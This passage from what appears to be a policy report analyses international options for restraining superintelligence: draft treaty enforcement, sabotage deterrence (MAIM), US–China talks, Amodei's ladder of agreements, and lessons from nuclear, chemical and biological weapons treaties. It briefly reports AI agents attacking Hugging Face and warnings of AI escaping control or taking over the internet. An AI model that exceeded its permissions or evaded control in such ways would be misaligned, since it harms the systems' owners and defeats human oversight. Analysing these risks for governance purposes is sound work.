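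A reward for membership also has to last. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that tied many countries' access to chips to security conditions, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the rule as a sign that governments are willing to make market access conditional, but its withdrawal is at least as good a sign of how quickly one government can cancel the offer. A country that had spent money on safeguards to qualify would be reluctant to do so again.

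Poorer countries might reasonably object to the arrangement. Belfield concedes that critics could attack it, like the NPT, for dividing the world into states that are allowed to have a powerful technology and states that are not. Scholefield and colleagues suggest sharing AI technology and resources with countries behind the frontier, which would give them a reason to join. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks could pay for trial projects in health care, farming advice and education that use chips with built-in safeguards.

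Trager and colleagues would offer countries help with regulation, as happens in aviation. After ICAO found a serious safety problem in a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. Such help makes it easier to comply but doesn't address the complaint that richer countries wrote the rules. Trager and colleagues would therefore also give countries without frontier developers seats on the organisation's board.

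Rewarding countries with chips also creates a security risk, because every 100,000 H100s that members send abroad give another country the means to break out in 29 days. Members could avoid this by offering access to models on their own servers instead, but the recipient would then depend on the members, who could withdraw that access at any time.

### Sanctions and force in the draft halt

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that goes much further than trade restrictions. A member suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The executive council may then order an inspection, and the suspect must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If everyone acted immediately, this would take about a week, so a complaint on the first day of the 29-day run would lead to an inspection with three weeks left.

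If the council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. But because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The draft therefore lets a member act without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The target may be another member or a country that never signed. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If it uses force, it must publicly explain what it is attacking and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seize territory or try to change the target's government. Other members promise not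 to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

Leaving the treaty would not protect a country from punishment. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters and the machines for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose this rule to avoid a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. UN sanctions followed, but North Korea kept its weapons. The rule is stricter than the NPT's, but only the threat of attack would give a government determined to build superintelligence a reason to obey it.

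Sanctions have a mixed record in the cases that Scher and colleagues cite. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. This arrangement worked until the United States abandoned it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Sanctions also took years to bring Iran to an agreement, which is far too slow for a breakout of 29 days.

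The legal argument for force is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and its owner will probably say that it is safe. Members could agree to allow such strikes, but a country that had not signed would not have consented to them.

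### Deterrence by sabotage

Some researchers expect countries to threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends an idea that Dan Hendrycks had proposed with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable lead. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so neither would try to build superintelligence.

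The threats could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the chip supply chain. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* adds attacks on the energy supply. The situation is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to watch each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better algorithm, so a country might attack too late or attack a project nowhere near superintelligence. Treaty inspections would reduce this problem, which is one reason to combine a treaty with MAIM.

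An attack also has to come while it can still prevent more capable AI, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies as a key assumption. If the developer has already copied its model to other sites, destroying one data centre may achieve little. Even successful sabotage usually only delays a programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

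*Against racing to AGI* warns that developers may learn to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs. Countries could then stop a rival only by threatening missile strikes, which would make the balance dangerously unstable. Supporters of such threats can reply that great powers will consider these attacks even if this is not official policy, so it is better to agree on warning signs and limits in advance. This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

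### The risk of war

Whether a strike could be worth the risk depends largely on how dangerous the attacker thinks the project is. Suppose that state A values a catastrophe from AI at −1000, as before, and a nuclear war at −500. If A thinks B's project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, stopping it is worth 50 to A, so a strike isn't worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. If A instead puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, it might accept up to a 50% chance of nuclear war. B presumably thinks its project is safe, so it would see the strike as unprovoked.

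Scher and colleagues treat military action as a last resort and expect leaders who understood superintelligence to support it. They also think stating the rules openly makes a mistaken or dishonest attack less likely. Clear rules would help more against a small country that misjudged how others would react than against a nuclear power, whose rivals might not dare to enforce them. Nuclear powers are among the countries most able to build superintelligence.

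Stopping a run without an attack would be much safer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if chips are in a few monitored data centres, an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point. Inspectors already there could ask for this within minutes of finding a violation. The host government could refuse and expel them, but that would reveal its intentions at the start of the 29 days, when other countries still had time to negotiate.

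## Who would have to agree, and how negotiations could proceed

Inspections and penalties matter only once governments have agreed to something, and so far the leading AI powers have agreed to very little. Who has to agree depends on the rule. A limit on training could start with the United States and China, which have the leading developers, and the few countries that make advanced chips. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons needs many more countries, because a small group could do this almost anywhere. Governments are currently trying three routes to agreement.

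| Route | Who takes part | What it can bind | What it had produced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | Two governments | The leading developers, through national law | A dialogue, a planned incident channel, an unwritten understanding on military AI and a promise of "joint guardrails" |
| Coalition | Willing states and companies | Only its own members | A human rights treaty and the voluntary Paris Call |
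| UN framework | Up to 193 states | States that ratify a treaty, or all states if the Security Council orders it | A yearly dialogue, a scientific panel and a call for a framework within a year |

### A deal between the United States and China

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House published a fact sheet covering trade, aircraft, rare earths, Iran and North Korea. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists no item on AI. In Washington in September, the two leaders set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on the incident channel. But as the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

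Trump sounded different after the Shenzhen meeting in November. Back in Washington, he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

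The official accounts do not define the guardrails. Xi repeated his call for human control of AI and asked for more coordination to prevent safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which might or might not include AI. The White House had not published an account by the time CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Both governments have already publicly endorsed human control of AI, talks about risk and alerts about incidents. The guardrails therefore include at least these measures, none of which limits what either country may build.

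The American government wants to reduce shared dangers without giving up its lead. Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the press conference where he announced the guardrails. The economist Cui Fan says Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks while it keeps its technological advantage, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. His reading is fair, since Trump would sell China only older chips, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

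China says it wants more international rules, preferably through the UN. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China also objects to American export controls, which it sees as an attempt to hold it back. But in Shenzhen, Xi committed China only to more communication and coordination and did not offer to slow down Chinese developers.

Any deal also has to outlast the leaders who make it. Trump can reach a political understanding by himself, but a later president could abandon it. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the US Senate. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA left Trump less room to deliver on his promises. On AI, it could give him more room, because Democrats sponsor two of the bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

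### Coalitions of willing states and companies

Other countries don't have to wait for the two powers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, including to countries outside Europe. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under Biden, signed on the first day. Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

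Members must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each member may either apply the same duties or deal with the risks in its own way.

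The convention excludes national defence and exempts activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which AI agents broke into a hospital's records might therefore be covered, but an ordinary training run would not, even if it produced a model that nobody could control. This makes the convention much more useful against unfair decisions by public bodies than against existential risk.

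The convention is also slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, and nobody ratified it in the first year. Once it is in force, members will report to a conference of the parties, which can't fine them.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, is broader but not binding. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" seem to let each company decide that a test isn't needed.

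A coalition without the United States and China cannot slow the leading developers directly. It can set conditions for selling AI in its own markets, as the EU does, and some possible members control things developers need. The Dutch government, for instance, decides whether ASML may export its chipmaking machines. Using that power to slow American companies would start a serious dispute with an ally, so a coalition probably works best for standards that the United States might later adopt.

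### The UN route

Countries without frontier developers would also suffer from a catastrophe, and the UN is the only one of the three routes that gives nearly all of them a say. When the General Assembly created its scientific panel in August 2025, it also set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments, companies and campaign groups use the dialogue to compare experience with non-military AI. Each meeting ends with a non-binding summary by its two chairs.

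In Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor would inherit the deadline and face an American government that had rejected global control of AI two months before the speech.

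The UN Security Council can impose duties on all 193 member states without each of them ratifying a treaty. It did this in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If the United States and China agreed to ban AI help with biological weapons, they could ask the Council to extend the ban to every member state. A Council order would be less suitable for limiting AI training, because many countries might resent an order that stopped their universities from training models.

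### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an order in which to negotiate. In January 2026 he still thought that slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. By September he was calling for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons, that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither was a change in China's behaviour. In the earlier two-state example, this means he had raised his estimate of *p*, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe.

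Amodei wants companies to use the time to study and align their models. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan starts inside companies, with the outside evaluators described earlier. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. The last part is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. ABC News reports that Amodei distinguishes several levels of difficulty here:

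- The most feasible agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
- It would be harder to agree on testing models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
- A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still.

Each of these steps demands more than the one before. Both governments could accept the ban without giving up much. Shared testing would delay releases and could reveal what a country's best models can do. A speed limit would require both countries to give up progress they want, and somebody would have to define speed. Regulators could, for example, cap the compute that developers use for automated research or require a minimum time between one model and the next. A developer could get round a minimum time by calling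 the next model an update. Enforcing a cap on automated research would require inspectors to verify what the chips were doing, which they can't yet do.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the speed limit proposal to domestic law, outlining American legislation that would include limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to maintain its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation. Keeping the controls makes the proposal easier to defend in Washington but gives China less reason to accept it. Anthropic would also benefit, since a limit that applied equally to everyone would make it harder for competitors to overtake a leading developer.

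### The industry's response and the White House accord

The heads of competing companies welcomed the September essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). He separately said it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details still needed work. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only specific commitment in these replies, and none of the three said how much their own company would slow down.

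In July, over 1,000 people at leading AI companies had gone further by signing a petition asking the US government to support a mechanism to "deliberately pace" development.

In 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and he favoured selling American chips to China. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Yet both men later signed a voluntary code, the White House accord of 29 September, alongside Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Huang has since left Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, while Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign.

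Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord adds no legal requirements. Besides the internal and outside checks described earlier, it calls for companies to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to stop the models from entering other people's systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor and no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The accord also sets no speed limit, so it adopts little of the second part of Amodei's plan. It adopts a weaker form of the first part, with an auditor in place of evaluators who work inside the company.

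Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Signing one evidently doesn't reliably predict whether a company would sign the other, let alone accept a binding treaty.

Companies could go further by themselves, but competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that restrict competition. Amodei has asked for exemptions in specific areas. Altman said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation. That is true of its own testing but less clearly true of a joint slowdown. A law that set the same limit for every company would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. It could also protect a cautious company from investors who want it to move faster. Anthropic and OpenAI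 have filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, though Altman has postponed OpenAI's sale until at least 2027.

### Whether bans are futile

In 2023 the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, argued that bans on AI development would be futile because rival countries would not join them. After Amodei's essay, Das (2026) reported a similar objection in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, quoting Pankit Desai, head of the cybersecurity company Sequretek, who thinks China might go ahead if the United States stopped. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed of AI development are "just deluding themselves".

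Events in 2026 only partly support the objection. China joined a dialogue, accepted an incident channel and, according to the American account, agreed on human control of military AI, while Trump publicly refused to slow down. But China has accepted only measures that do not restrict its developers. Neither government has publicly proposed a mutual limit on development to the other, so nobody knows whether either would refuse.

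One reply to R Street is that the rivals' interests overlap, since an AI system that escaped human control would endanger China as much as the United States. This reply works only if leaders believe the danger is real. A president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will focus only on winning the race, and diplomats cannot change that by pointing to a shared interest.

Governments can also limit the harm from cheating by building an agreement in stages. Suppose a state would lose 100 if it carried out the whole agreement at once while its rival cheated. If the two sides divide the agreement into ten equal steps and check each one before taking the next, the state would lose only 10 if its rival cheated on a step.

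But the steps on Amodei's ladder carry very unequal risks. A ban on AI help with biological weapons might put 1 of the 100 at risk, shared testing 9, and the speed limit the remaining 90. A state could complete the first two steps safely and still have almost as much reason to fear the last. Staging would work better if negotiators also divided the speed limit into steps, for instance by starting with a mild limit on a few declared data centres and tightening it after each successful inspection.

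Time is another problem. The two governments' May summit produced no reported agreement on AI, and they took until November to promise unspecified guardrails. If Amodei's September warning about a takeover of the internet within six to twelve months is roughly right, negotiators will need to start discussing each step before they finish the previous one. They could quickly sign a ban on biological weapons while technical teams work out how to measure a speed limit.

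In a trust dilemma, leaders can also make restraint futile by saying that it is. If an American president announces that his country will never slow down, Chinese leaders have less reason to restrain their own developers, and if they don't, the president will seem to have been right.

### What a slowdown would do to the American lead

A related worry is that a slowdown would give a rival the lead. How quickly that happens would depend on who slows down and by how much. Trump says the United States leads by a year or more. Suppose the lead equals twelve months of progress at today's speed, and that China now advances as fast as the United States.

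| United States | China | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed | Half speed | Never |
| Half speed | Today's speed | 24 months |
| Stopped | Today's speed | 12 months |
| Today's speed | Four times today's speed | 4 months |

If the United States alone slowed AI development briefly, it would lose less of its lead than critics suggest. Six months at half speed would shorten that lead by three months, and developers could spend the time on safety. But a slowdown lasting years would eliminate the lead.

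The last row shows the danger that worries Amodei most. He argues that the United States would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, but that holds only if China slows as well. If both countries promised to limit self-improving AI and China secretly broke the promise, he writes, the result could be China's "geopolitical dominance". If the American lead were only six months, which is closer to Scher and colleagues' estimate, China would catch up in two months, and inspectors would have to discover the violation within weeks. Copying American models could shorten these times, while a shortage of chips could lengthen them.

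The design of a limit also affects who gains from it. A speed limit keeps the leader ahead, because both countries advance at the same rate. A ceiling, such as a cap on training compute, lets the country behind catch up until both reach it. The United States would therefore probably prefer a speed limit and China a ceiling. Amodei compares his speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while preserving each country's deterrent. But a missile cap is a ceiling, and it suited two countries that both had large arsenals. Global Times describes three-way nuclear negotiations as neither fair nor realistic because China's arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's. Chinese officials could make the same objection to an AI agreement that kept their country in second place.

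In the earlier example, suppose China would have a 30% chance of winning an open race. Winning is worth 100, coming second 10 and catastrophe −1000, so racing is worth 37 if there is no catastrophe. If an agreement that keeps China behind is worth 20, China should prefer it only if Chinese leaders put the risk of catastrophe from racing above about 1.6%. If the United States raised the agreement's value to 35 by adding access to chips or medical AI, a risk of about 0.2% would be enough. Better terms would therefore make an agreement possible with Chinese leaders who take the danger much less seriously than Amodei does. The United States would have to weigh that benefit against the help the chips would give China if the agreement failed.

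## What the record of past treaties shows

Governments may sign a treaty that changes very little. The broadest evidence on how often this happens is a statistical review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. If the same were true of AI treaties, a new one would probably disappoint, so it matters how the team reached this conclusion and which treaties it covers.

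### How Hoffman and colleagues measured treaties

Over about ten years, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team had published its plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which listed comparisons by subject, enforcement and number of members, so it is less likely that they looked for striking comparisons afterwards.

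The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, child labour and human rights. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). In a hypothetical example, one treaty raises trade by 3% with a standard error of 1 point, and another cuts pollution by 20% with a standard error of 15 points. The trade treaty's Z-statistic is 3, which is strong evidence of some effect. The pollution treaty's is 1.3, which researchers would normally report as no significant effect, even though its true effect may be much larger than the trade treaty's.

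Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall, and a few seemed to do harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

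Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by small groups also did better, and in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. On that evidence, a deal among the United States, China and a few chipmaking countries looks more promising than a UN framework.

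The effects were largest in studies that measured from the date of signing. Studies that measured from ratification found much smaller effects, and those that measured from entry into force found none. The team concludes that negotiating a treaty changes governments' behaviour more than the legal duty does. But governments may sign a treaty because they have already decided to change, which would produce the same pattern.

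### What the synthesis leaves out

The finding on enforcement rests on very few treaties. Yun's *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 did, including all the security treaties. The evidence that penalties help outside trade and finance therefore comes from two environmental treaties. It is reasonable to expect penalties to help security treaties too, but none of those in the synthesis had any.

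The finding on oversight is also a poor guide to AI inspections. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means a committee reads reports written by governments, which is very different from inspectors counting chips.

The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study those for which many countries publish comparable figures. The synthesis also excluded agreements between only two countries, including the Cold War arms treaties that a deal between the United States and China would most resemble. Treaties meant to prevent rare catastrophes are also hard to evaluate, because nobody knows how many nuclear wars, for example, would have happened without them.

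To measure a treaty's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used a forecast based on cigarette consumption in earlier years. This was possible because people were already smoking before the treaty, but no superintelligence has been built, so a ban on building one has no earlier trend to forecast from. Other studies compare members with non-members, which can mislead when the countries that join differ from those that don't. Suppose that ten countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons, and that those ten stay out of a treaty while the other 90 join. The treaty would appear to work perfectly even if it changed no country's behavior.

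The research on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has this problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS considers a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the most credible. They matched members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join, and estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matching can't be perfect, but a hidden difference would have to be large to reverse the result.

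Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty that mostly attracts willing countries can still restrain them later. For example, a government that wants nuclear weapons may come to power after its predecessor joined the NPT, and expelling the inspectors would then reveal its plans.

Later work on environmental bodies is slightly more encouraging. Böhmelt (2026), in *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, studied six international organisations between 2008 and 2018. Countries had less fine-particle air pollution when the organisations working with them performed better. But the best performance was associated with only about 3% less pollution than the worst.

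### Promises that are easy to keep

Some treaties may achieve little because governments designed them to require little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their agreements without the threat of punishment. Downs and his colleagues compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

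Their model of two countries with 100% tariffs shows why harder promises need stronger enforcement. Each country gains by cheating on a joint tariff cut, and the other can punish it by raising tariffs again for a while. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because they make cheating more tempting. Even a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general point applies to AI. The American and Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons needs almost no enforcement because neither government seems to want AI to make the decision, while a cap on training would need a great deal.

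High compliance is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* notes that a rule can also change states' behaviour a lot even if they often break it. An ambitious pollution treaty can do much good this way, but a ban on superintelligence can't rely on partial compliance.

### Four treaties compared

Individual cases can show how a treaty worked, which an average cannot. Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it. Critics object that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and built by private companies, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it does not hold, because it helps to know in advance which policies would not transfer to AI.

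| Treaty | What it bans | How members check | What follows a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Nuclear weapons, for all members except five | International inspectors visit nuclear sites | Inspectors report to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions | Few new nuclear powers; North Korea left and built weapons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones on request | Loss of rights, or referral to the Security Council | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria continued attacks |
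| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Making or keeping biological weapons | No inspections; members report on themselves | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Gases that damage the ozone layer, in stages | Members report figures; scientists measure the air | Usually help to comply, then possible loss of rights | Members phased out 98% of the gases |

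### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites but can't punish violators. Its 35-member board refers violations to the UN Security Council. In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear work in Iran that inspectors had not discovered. The IAEA then inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations, which gave other countries a finding they could act on rather than only an accusation by the government's enemies.

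Only North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in its first 50 years, and no country built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Members disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate.

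The nuclear case is most relevant to AI because both technologies need scarce physical inputs that inspectors can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding limits on compute. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has stayed roughly the same for decades, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Governments also own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies train frontier models and sell them to the public.

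The two cases differ even more in what they require of the strongest states. The NPT let the leading powers keep their weapons and mainly stopped others from catching up. Hatz describes an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. The United States and China might agree to a similar treaty that keeps frontier AI training out of other countries, but the NPT is little evidence that they would limit their own.

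Treaties between Washington and Moscow are better evidence on that question. Under START I, which cut both sides' long-range nuclear forces, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and examined every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. They intended the treaty to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, as Scher and colleagues recount. In 2022 Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, and in 2023 it suspended its participation over Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

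Rival powers can therefore accept very intrusive inspections for years, but a quarrel about something else can end the inspections. When these treaties broke down, each side still had more than enough warheads to deter the other. By contrast, if a limit on AI training broke down, one side might soon gain a decisive advantage.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and the strongest inspection rights of the four treaties. Any member may request a challenge inspection of another, which can't refuse, and the inspectors can arrive at about 12 hours' notice. The 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The draft AI halt, by contrast, lets the United States or China block a council decision alone.

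By 2024 no member had ever used this power to request a challenge inspection, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. But by July 2023, routine inspections had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total.

Syria's case shows that the treaty can do little to stop a determined government with a powerful ally. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons, and members suspended some of its rights only in 2021. Wasil and colleagues explain that Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the Security Council. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russia itself had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, but the treaty's inspectorate did not open an official inspection because it considered the evidence insufficient.

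Of the three weapons treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt best with private industry. Factories use many of the chemicals found in weapons to make pesticides, plastics and medicines, so the treaty could not simply ban them. It combines lists of chemicals with limits on quantity, and each member must set up a national authority to make its companies comply. An AI treaty could copy this structure, with data centres in place of factories and national regulators overseeing developers, as in jurisdictional certification.

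The comparison with chemical weapons is much weaker on military value. Modern armies can protect their soldiers against gas, and the great powers had more effective weapons by the time they gave it up. Generals are unlikely to consider advanced AI so easy to counter or replace. The list of banned substances also changes slowly because new nerve agents are rare, whereas AI developers release new models every few weeks.

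### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 187 members but no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that a country that cheated could still hide work at undeclared sites and that visits might expose companies' secrets. AI developers could make both objections to inspections of their own laboratories.

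The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and set up a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, the following year. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, and prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles. Throughout this time, the Soviet Union was one of three governments responsible for administering the treaty. The United States had stopped its own programme in 1969, so complying required little of it, while the Soviet Union gained an advantage from cheating as long as others complied.

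The West got one strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. The programme stayed largely hidden until the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989.

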